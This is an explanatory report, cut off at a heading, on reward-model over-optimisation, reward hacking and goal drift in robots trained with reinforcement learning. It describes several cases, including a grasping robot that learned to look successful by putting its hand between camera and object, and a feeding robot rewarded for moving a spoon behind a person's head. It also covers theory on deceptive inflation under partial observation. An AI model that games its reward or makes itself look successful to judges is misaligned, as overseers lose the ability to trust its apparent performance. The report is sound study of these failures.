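# Reward-model over-optimisation and goal drift in robots that learn, under distribution shift

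## How robots are trained on learned rewards, and how the task can be lost

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, the result receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Robot builders used to write the reward by hand for each task. Increasingly, they train a second neural network, the reward model, to calculate the reward from camera images and a description of the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 methods that use large pretrained models for this purpose. A reward model makes errors, and a robot that trains against it for long enough tends to encounter them. The robot's behaviour can then come to serve something other than the assigned task, even though nobody has changed the task.

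### The training loop

Suppose a robot with one arm, a gripper and a camera is given the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". The robot's policy is the learned function that turns its observations into actions. It repeatedly takes the latest image and the instruction and outputs a small movement of the arm. One full attempt at the task is called a rollout. The policy has usually learned to imitate human demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts. Researchers measure later change against this starting version, called the reference policy. In this example, the reference policy gets the cup onto the shelf in half of its rollouts.

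Training then repeats three steps. The policy runs a batch of rollouts. The reward model scores each one from its video and the instruction, giving, say, 0.9 if the cup ends up on the shelf and 0.2 if the gripper drops it on the way. The learning algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less so. Over many batches the average score rises, and if the scores are accurate, the cup reaches the shelf more often.

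Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the objective in its standard form. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The cup appears nowhere in this formula. What the designers want reaches the policy only through r, which is therefore a proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want. Experimenters measure it separately, from the simulator's own record of where the objects are, from human labels, or from a stronger "gold" reward model.

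In an early version of the loop, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also had people compare new clips of the robot's behaviour throughout training, and kept refitting the reward model to their answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But general-purpose reward models for robots often stay frozen during training, as in the *CriticHack* experiments (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), so they repeat the same errors in every batch.

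### Why robot builders learn the reward

In a simulator, a hand-written reward for the cup task takes only a few lines of code, because the program already has the coordinates of the cup and shelf. In a real kitchen, those coordinates aren't available. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the usual solutions: build a computer-vision system to find the objects, write task-specific rules to extract a reward from the pixels, or fit every environment with instruments. All of them take manual work that may not be reusable for the next task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) starts from the same problem and trains a real robot from images on a similar task, placing a book on a bookshelf.

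Even with perfect coordinates, the reward rule is easy to get wrong. A reward for the height of the cup rewards a robot for holding it in the air forever. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple rule will often produce behaviour that satisfies the rule without doing what its writer wanted.

Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having people score every rollout would take a lot of work. Fitting a reward model to a sample of human judgments greatly reduces that work. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the runs with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of the raters' time. The reduction is even larger for a robot that must follow many instructions, since a single reward model can take the instruction as an input. However,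 a reward model's errors are much harder to inspect than those of a short formula.

### Reward models from comparisons

Asking someone to rate a clip of a robot at 6.5 or 7 out of 10 produces noisy numbers. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could more easily say which of two clips, each one or two seconds long, was better. To turn such choices into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise results:

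P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the reward model's total output over clip A. Suppose clip A shows the gripper setting the cup on the shelf and scores 2, while clip B shows it hovering nearby and scores 1. The predicted probability that a person chooses A is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people chose A 95% of the time, the gap between the two scores would have to widen from 1 to about 2.9 to match.

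In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise predicts who wins. Scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73% because only the difference matters, so a single score doesn't show whether the cup is on the shelf. In their survey, Liang and colleagues conclude that such scores are meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training comparisons. The network still scores kinds of rollout that no one ever compared, and the learning algorithm treats those scores like any others.

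### Progress reward models

A score that arrives only at the end of a rollout gives the policy little to learn from. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a final success signal cannot show whether a particular movement advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work. A progress reward model instead estimates from video how much of the instructed task is complete. Many of these models now build on a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text.

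The easiest way to label a robot's progress is by elapsed time, which requires no annotator. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames as t/T complete. In an eight-second video of the cup task, the frame at two seconds, when the gripper closes, gets 0.25, and the frame at six seconds, when the cup hangs over the shelf, gets 0.75. The method assumes that later frames are closer to completion, which is roughly true of a clean demonstration but false if the robot drops the cup and then moves its arm aimlessly until time runs out.

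Some common tests would not reveal a model that had learned only to track elapsed time. One metric, value-order correlation, measures how closely the scores on successful videos follow elapsed time. For their survey, Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, along with a control that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time. The control scored a perfect 1.000 on this metric, higher than every evaluator.

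Failed rollouts teach a model what lack of progress looks like, but they have no t/T label, and the large public collections of robot video consist mostly of successes, so developers construct failures themselves. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on progress labels and on comparisons between a success and a failure at the same instruction, between videos of different tasks, and between a forward clip and one that runs partly backwards. Lee and colleagues cut successful videos short and rewrote instructions so that the same video became a failure or a near miss, then trained their model to grade whole rollouts from 1 to 5. These methods broaden the training data, but only to the kinds of failure the developers constructed. For example, a rewound video only loosely resembles a robot dropping a cup, because it shows motion in reverse and a real fall does not.

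Lee and colleagues found evidence that more accurate reward models produce better policies on average. They compared reward models at different stages of training in three simulated manipulation tasks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out rollouts and the performance of the policy trained with that model. The correlation does not show that a particular accurate model is safe to optimise, because the held-out rollouts were recorded before the policy had trained against that model.

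### Two kinds of distribution shift, and a way to measure one

A learned function is most reliable on inputs like those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones the function later receives, and in robots it has two quite different causes.

A robot's working conditions can change long after training ends, for example when someone moves the camera, buys taller cups or switches on a lamp. The policy may then make mistakes, and the reward model may score the results wrongly. According to Zhang and colleagues, robustness tests for progress models cover conditions such as changes of viewpoint, occlusion, distracting objects and altered backgrounds.

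Even when nothing in the kitchen has moved, training can also shift the policy towards behaviour absent from the reward model's training data. Suppose every successful training video ends with an empty gripper drawing back from the shelf, and the reward model relies on this cue. The cue is almost always right on the reference policy's rollouts, so the model passes its held-out test. But in 1% of rollouts, the gripper closes on air, travels to the shelf, opens and draws back, while the cup stays on the table. The reward model gives this behaviour a score of 0.9. The learning algorithm has no other information, so it makes the behaviour more frequent, just as it does with real successes. An error that affected 1% of rollouts at the start can affect a large share of them later, and a test on the old rollouts gives little warning of this.

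Researchers often track this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each possible outcome, take its probability p under the new policy and q under the reference policy, compute p × ln(p/q), and add up the results. The unit is the nat. If the reference policy puts the cup on the shelf in 50% of rollouts and the trained policy does so in 90%, the divergence is

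0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

A fall from 50% to 10% would also give 0.37, since the formula doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Raising a behaviour from 1% of rollouts to 90% gives about 3.8 nats, ten times as much. Large values thus point to behaviour that used to be rare, and a reward model that learned from the old rollouts was trained on few examples of it. A real policy has far more than two possible actions, and the calculation covers all of them. Developers also use the divergence to limit how far the policy moves, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward during training.

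### Three places where the task can be lost

The first is the reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adopts a definition in which a reward is misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting that mismatch, as the robot does when it visits the shelf without the cup. The term describes behaviour and applies equally to hand-written rewards.

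The terms reward misidentification and over-optimisation describe other aspects of the same problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has a low error on test data but still produces poor behaviour once a policy optimises it. They observed that optimisation drove the policy away from the reward model's training data, to where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Over-optimisation describes how the two rewards change during training. The true reward rises with the learned reward for a while, then falls as the learned reward keeps rising.

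One training run can show all three, but they don't always occur together. Luo and colleagues trained robots whose success rate rose, but the robots also performed the instructed action on the wrong object more often. This is reward hacking without a fall in the success rate, so a developer who watched only for over-optimisation would have missed it.

The second place exists only when the robot practises in a learned simulator. Real rollouts are slow, and someone has to reset the scene and watch for accidents. Some developers therefore train a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action, and let the policy practise on its predictions. *VLAW* (2026) describes such simulators as prone to over-optimism, because successful demonstrations dominate their training data. If the gripper releases a cup half over the edge of a shelf, the simulator may show the cup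 staying put when a real one would fall. The reward model can then judge the predicted video correctly and still reward a failure. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds that the policy's behaviour shifts during reinforcement learning, so a fixed simulator may no longer fit it. This is the same training-made shift, now affecting the simulator. Both over-optimisation and reward hacking can arise here, because the policy can exploit the simulator's errors.

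Errors in the reward remain even after the simulator is corrected. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. They point out that if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions from the world model could make the policy more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

The third place the task can be lost is the policy itself. Suppose the reward is correct in every training rollout, but the cup was always the only red object in the room. "Put the cup on the shelf" and "put the red thing on the shelf" then earn identical rewards, and nothing in training favours the first. When the robot later sees a blue cup beside a red bowl, it may skilfully place the bowl on the shelf. If it does, the policy had already learned the wrong goal in training, and the new scene exposed it. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It also occurred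 in the video game CoinRun, where an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Ngo and colleagues distinguish it from capability misgeneralisation, in which the policy acts incompetently in the new situation, for example by repeatedly dropping the blue cup.

A developer can often tell whether the reward model, the simulator or the learned goal is at fault by scoring a failed rollout again. If the reward model rates the real failure highly, the reward model is wrong. If it rates the real failure low but had rated the simulated version highly, the simulator is the likely cause. If the rewards were right throughout training and the robot now does the wrong thing skilfully, it has probably learned another goal. Tien and colleagues used the first check and found that their learned rewards scored the badly behaved policies higher than policies trained on the true reward.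 This showed that the fault was in the learned reward rather than the learning algorithm.

In this report, "goal drift" means any change in the goal a robot's behaviour serves while its assigned task stays the same, whichever part of the training loop caused it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, use the term more narrowly for a language-model agent's tendency to depart from an instructed goal over a long context, without any further training. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models largely resisted this kind of drift in the stock-trading simulation used in the earlier study, but that many drifted when they continued a weaker agent's record.

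## The grasping robot that learned to look successful (2017)

The earliest of the eight cases comes from 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained simulated robots from people's choices between short clips, without a hand-written reward. One robot learned to do backflips. Another was supposed to grasp objects, but learned to hold its hand where it looked on camera as if it had grasped them.

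### Teaching a backflip with 900 choices

The robots were simple bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and an arm that reaches for a dot, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. While the policy practised, a program sent people pairs of clips of its behaviour to compare and refitted the reward model to their answers. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies performed nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward in all eight standard robot tasks.

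People saw only a small part of the robot's behaviour, so it mattered which clips they compared. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of people's answers. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. A person's answer is likely to be more informative when the models put the chance that the person prefers the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 than when all three put it at 0.9. This selection did not reliably help, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. A follow-up on video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), went back to random selection because the ensemble had brought no improvement and slowed the updates.

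A quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks came from the untrained policy. The rest came throughout training, at a falling rate that had halved by the two-millionth step. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later.

The backflip was a harder test because no true reward existed for it. The researchers judged the clips themselves and needed about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Meanwhile, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly than the one trained on human comparisons.

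### The hand between the camera and the object

The same post describes the grasping failure, in which the robot held its hand between the camera and the object and so appeared to have a grip. The evaluators mistook this for a grasp, so the reward model learned to score it highly and training made it more frequent. OpenAI shows the behaviour in a short animation but gives no figures for how often it occurred or how many comparisons led to it.

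The reward model had correctly predicted people's choices, but those choices were wrong. More comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the mistake, and a held-out test would have missed it, because people would have labelled the test data using the same camera view.

OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This solved this particular problem, but somebody had to notice the trick first, and the lines show only depth. They would not show, for example, whether the fingers grip the object firmly enough to lift it.

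Christiano and colleagues used standard robot tasks whose usual rewards penalise large motor torques. Torque is another quantity that a viewer can't see in a video, so they removed the penalty from the true reward. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but the owner of a real arm may still care about strain on the motors.

### Judges who see only part of the scene

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of such failures and mentions the robot hand as an earlier example. In its model, the judge sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest from what is visible, and compares rollouts by the return expected under that belief, G_obs. Given enough comparisons, ordinary preference learning recovers G_obs, up to a constant, instead of the true return, G. Training then maximises the average of G_obs.

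The judge can err in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the optimal policy, the one with the highest true return. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average G_obs are both higher than the optimal policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its average true return are both lower. A policy that overjustifies gives up real performance to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who fills the whole weekly meeting with last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

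A small invented example shows both failures in the grasping task. A secure grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. The robot has three options:

- A plain grasp works in 60% of rollouts, and in the others the object visibly slips away.
- Hovering in front of the object never works, but always produces the same picture as a successful plain grasp.
- Grasping the object and then turning it towards the camera works in 50% of rollouts, because the turn shakes some objects loose.

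Let p be the judge's belief that a hand covering the object is really holding it.

| Behaviour | True return | Average G_obs, trusting judge (p = 1) | Average G_obs, sceptical judge (p = 0.2) | Average G_obs with depth lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grasp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Hover | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Grasp and show | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the trusting judge, training selects hovering, and the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1, which is deceptive inflation. With the sceptical judge, training selects the grasp followed by the display. Compared with the plain grasp, this reduces the average underestimation error from 0.48 to 0 but also lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.5, which is overjustification. Training doesn't select the plain grasp at any level of trust, because hovering scores p and the plain grasp only 0.6p. Adding the depth lines allows training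 to select it, because they make the two pictures look different.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Suppose that what the judge sees is a fixed function of the scene, that the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and that the truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error in every rollout. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises average G_obs and lowers average G, so the gap between them grows. That can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

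A learning algorithm could correct for some of this if it were given an accurate model of the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated judges on small software-installation problems. Ordinary preference learning missed the best policy in all four settings. The corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

The correction has a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose p is 0.8 and the comparisons show that the judge values the ambiguous picture at 0.8. A grasp worth 1 and a hover worth 0 would explain this, but so would a grasp worth 0.75 and a hover worth 1. If no other view separates the two outcomes, the algorithm can't identify the correct pair, and under the second pair it should hover. Adding a second camera to the robot may therefore help more than improving the model of the judge.

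### What happened when the comparisons stopped

Accurate feedback doesn't prevent reward hacking if it all comes too early. Christiano and colleagues repeated their training using only comparisons gathered at the start. A program that knew the true reward judged the comparisons, so none were mislabelled. The policies still performed poorly, with 700 comparisons in the robot tasks and about 5,000 in the Atari games. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

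They attribute this to a shift that training itself causes. The policy moves beyond the behaviour in the early clips, but the reward model has captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) add that the reward model has to extrapolate to these new situations and may overestimate the reward. An untrained Pong player loses most of its points, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence about losing and little about winning.

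Ibarz and colleagues examined the effect more directly in nine Atari games by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new policies on them from scratch. The frozen models had already been through a complete training run, but they did not do significantly better in any game than reward models that kept receiving feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

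Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind when feedback continued, and found persistent reward hacking only when it had stopped. A trick that becomes common in the policy's behaviour also becomes common in the clips, and the annotator can then mark it down. However, most of the feedback in their experiments came from a program with access to the game score, and such a program would not have counted the hovering hand as a grasp. Fresh feedback corrects the reward model's wrong guesses about new behaviour only if the judge can detect the problem.

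### Rewards that could not train a second policy

A reward model that has to keep changing to suit one policy may be of little use to any other. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by training two policies on each reward model. The first, the sampler, learned alongside the reward model and supplied the clips for comparison. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained a new, randomly initialised policy, the relearner, on it. If the reward model had captured the task, the relearner should have done about as well as the sampler.

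McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. Every run used 2,000 simulated comparisons, but the runs differed in how long the sampler practised between batches of comparisons, with total practice ranging from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five relearners on each reward model. More sampler practice made the samplers better but the relearners worse.

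McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the clips are the reason. A sampler with 8 million steps of practice soon runs well, so most of its comparisons are between two good clips. With 1 million steps, the clips cover bad, middling and good running more evenly. A new policy begins by flailing, so it needs a reward model that can distinguish slightly better flailing from slightly worse.

They found a related problem in a grid world with two rooms, where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The samplers spent little time in the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes gave parts of it spuriously high scores. Some relearners then earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well with one model or five, so a developer who tested only the samplers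 would not have noticed the difference. In another, smaller grid world, longer practice did not clearly harm relearners. McKinney and colleagues caution that their remedies may not carry over to larger problems.

These results are a reason not to treat such a reward model as a lasting record of the task. It reflects the judges' answers about one policy's behaviour at the stages that policy went through. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has at most learned a policy from preferences. This matters to developers who want to reuse the reward with a different robot or a stronger learning algorithm. The original comparisons may be more worth keeping than the reward model, particularly those of early, clumsy behaviour. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that it would adapt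 to new behaviour, which meant leaving out the older ones.

### Fresh feedback in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 robots were simulated, and the cost of human judgment still limits how closely researchers follow the original method. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most work on preference learning for robots replaces the human judge with a program that has access to the true reward. Experiments with such a program can reveal gaps in the reward model's training data, but they can't reproduce the mistakes a human judge makes because of a camera angle.

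Experiments with human judges are often small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a simulated window-opening task, 20 after every 10,000 steps. They also saw each clip's cumulative reward as a hint, so their choices weren't fully independent of the simulator.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, applied the method to real robot arms. They alternated between running the latest policy, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model and the policy, with 239 to 325 pairs of rollouts per task. Annotators compared each pair on several named qualities, such as speed or hygiene, because one overall choice can be ambiguous. For example, in the toast-plating task, one rollout may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers the toast with the gripper's fingers. Policies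 trained this way succeeded in 75% of rollouts on average over four tasks, compared with 34% for policies trained on a similar number of overall choices.

The judges' criteria also changed during training. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first checked whether each fold happened, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. Comparisons gathered only at the start would have contained little information about wrinkles.

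*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a method that uses other kinds of feedback. In each round, robots attempt a task, and people label the outcomes and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. The developers then use all the data collected so far to retrain a model that estimates how long the robot still needs to succeed. On some of the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the robots' output per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. Keeping the old data also avoids the narrowing that McKinney and colleagues observed.

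Some recent methods are designed to work without continued human supervision. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts people's live ratings into comparisons and combines reward models from several people, so that training can continue after they leave. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) repeats the 2017 diagnosis that a policy will reach unfamiliar situations where the rewards are misleadingly high. It adds an automatic check that gives a progress estimate less weight when forward and backward predictions disagree.

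Relying on a ready-made reward model was still risky in November 2026. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained a real arm on three tasks using Robometer, the progress reward model described earlier. On cup stacking, the success rate fell from 45% to 5% after training. In a recorded example of the task, Robometer's progress estimate had been about half before any cup moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. The reward also included a person's label of success or failure for each training attempt, but these labels did not prevent the decline.

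Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then fine-tuned Robometer on labelled failures and repeated the robot training. The failures came from four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the policy's own rollouts, videos of people and a simulation of the scene. Average success over the three tasks rose from 40% with the original reward model to between 60% and 73%, depending on the source.

Adding more failures did not always help. Fine-tuning the reward model on ten policy rollouts per task improved its scores on held-out videos, but using twenty made them worse than no fine-tuning, although the larger set also meant longer training. The held-out scores correlated only weakly with success on the robot (0.40 across 15 combinations of reward model and task). They showed the original model's failure on cup stacking but could not be used to rank the better reward models reliably.

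## The feeding robot with an accurate reward model and the wrong behaviour

The judges of the 2017 grasping robot gave wrong answers because the camera angle misled them. In simulated experiments that Tien and colleagues posted in 2022, every answer was right and the reward models ranked over 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the robots still misbehaved. One robot was supposed to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, but its reward model gave higher and higher scores as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head.

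### Accuracy and success in three tasks

In the Reacher task, a two-jointed robot arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a particular spot on a person's arm. Each simulator has a hand-written reward, which served as the true reward.

Tien and colleagues produced rollouts of varying quality by training an expert policy on the true reward and then replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. Their largest training set for each task had 324 rollouts. A program compared every pair and marked the rollout with the higher true reward as better, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. These comparisons cover little behaviour for their number, because each rollout appears in 323 of them.

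They trained a small neural network on these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other rollouts. They then froze the network and trained one policy on its scores for a million steps and a second policy on the true reward. The figures below are averages over three runs, and the last two columns give the learned reward's total score for each policy.

| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned score of first policy | Learned score of second policy |
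|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out another explanation for the poor performance, that the learning algorithm failed to find behaviour that scores well. In that case, the learned reward would have scored the competent policy above the incompetent one, but it scored the incompetent policy higher in all three tasks. This also distinguishes the case from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal.

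The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner from the previous section. With the largest training set, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true reward of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward was higher for the stronger policy (816) than for the weaker one (191), so the problem was in the reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues think the learned reward was sound because the true reward is simple. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

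Adding comparisons helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. It hardly helped in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, moving from the middle-sized set of comparisons to the largest raised the reward model's test accuracy from 0.962 to 0.966, but the true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

### Why the spoon goes behind the head

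The true reward in Feeding includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Distance is never negative, so the penalty shrinks as the spoon approaches the mouth and grows again if the spoon goes past. The learned reward instead uses the signed difference between the two positions along one axis, which changes from positive to negative as the spoon passes the mouth.

In this invented example, d is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in units of 10 cm, and is negative when the spoon is past the mouth. The correct score is −|d|, but the learned score is −d.

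| Position of the spoon | d | Correct score, −\|d\| | Learned score, −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 cm in front | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm beyond, inside the head | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 25 cm beyond, behind the head | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

In the training rollouts, the spoon was nearly always in front of the face. Both formulas give a reward difference of 1.5 between the first two rows, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a probability of 0.82 that the closer spoon wins. They therefore fit this comparison equally well, and more comparisons like it can't distinguish them. A single comparison between the third and last rows could, because the correct formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the spoon at the mouth wins, and the learned formula gives 0.08. A robot that keeps the spoon behind the head for 100 steps collects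 a learned reward of 250, while one that keeps it at the mouth collects nothing.

Tien and colleagues diagnosed the error with saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) had introduced the technique for learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. In the Feeding task, the reward's slope along the relevant axis stayed nearly constant, whereas a correct reward's slope would have changed sign once the spoon went behind the head.

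A reward model with the wrong formula can still produce a good policy. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on a grid world in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal square. The model learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. They then added a second goal, so one was always visible, which made the model's outputs wrong almost everywhere. But the outputs were slightly higher when the agent stood on a goal, and policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Saliency maps can reveal a suspicious formula, but researchers still have to find out what behaviour it rewards.

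The other two robots failed in different ways. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Angular velocity was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. If this weight is 0.01 and speeds in the training data go up to 10, speed adds at most 0.1 to the score, which is too little to change the result of many comparisons. But a policy that spins at 500 gains 5 points. In Itch Scratching, the reward model put too much weight on the commands to two of the arm's joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

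### What made the errors worse

In Reacher, the reward model received several inputs that don't affect the true reward, including joint angles and angular velocities. The policy's performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left more of these inputs in. Removing such inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the reward model's main error there was misusing an input that does affect the true reward, the difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions.

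They also simulated imperfect judges. One judge chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Another made no errors but skipped pairs in which both rollouts were poor. In both cases, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the policies were far worse. The result with skipped pairs fits the earlier finding by McKinney and colleagues that a reward model needs comparisons among bad rollouts. With noisy labels, enlarging the dataset could make the policy worse, although the proportion of wrong labels barely changed.

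Withholding relevant information from the reward model reduced performance the most. When the reward model had no information about the food, success in Feeding fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of rollouts without that information, so only the reward model needed it. The 0.973 success rate is well above the 0.603 in the main experiment, and Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the drop within this experiment is more informative than either 0.973 or 0.040 alone.

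Itch Scratching remained difficult even when the reward model had all the inputs it needed. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple cues that hold throughout a rollout and misses a rule that combines several inputs at particular moments.

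### Why validation accuracy gave little warning

Tien and colleagues estimated how far each policy had moved from the behaviour in its reward model's training data. They trained a classifier to tell apart 50 rollouts from the training data and 50 from the finished policy. If the classifier gives odds of 20 to 1 that a step came from the policy, that step is about 20 times as common in the policy's rollouts as in the training data. They averaged the logarithms of these odds to estimate the KL divergence in each direction, then added the two estimates.

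In Feeding, the shift was 4.7 with a perfect judge, 13.2 with the random judge and 45.7 when the reward model had no information about the food. Larger shifts usually accompanied worse policies. One exception was Reacher with the largest dataset, where the random judge reduced the shift slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7.

They also compared the learned rewards directly with the true one, using a measure called EPIC. It ignores differences between two rewards that can't affect which policy is best, and it gives 0 for rewards that are equivalent in this sense. The answer depends on which behaviour the comparison covers:

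| Reward model in Feeding | Distance from true reward on its training behaviour | Distance on the behaviour of policies in training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Random judge | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward model with the noisy labels does better on the old behaviour and worse on the new. The gaps are small, but Tien and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared a large reward network with a small one. A validation set resembles the first column because it comes from the same source as the training data. This helps explain why some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse policies than others with 0.985. Later experiments with visual reward models showed that, even on familiar behaviour, an average can hide a group of rollouts that the model consistently gets wrong.

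Tests on old rollouts can still catch a reward model that lacks essential information. With the food hidden, the distance was already 0.684 on the training behaviour, compared with 0.165 when the reward model had full information. However, these tests can't reveal an error that appears only behind the head.

### Wider data and better questions

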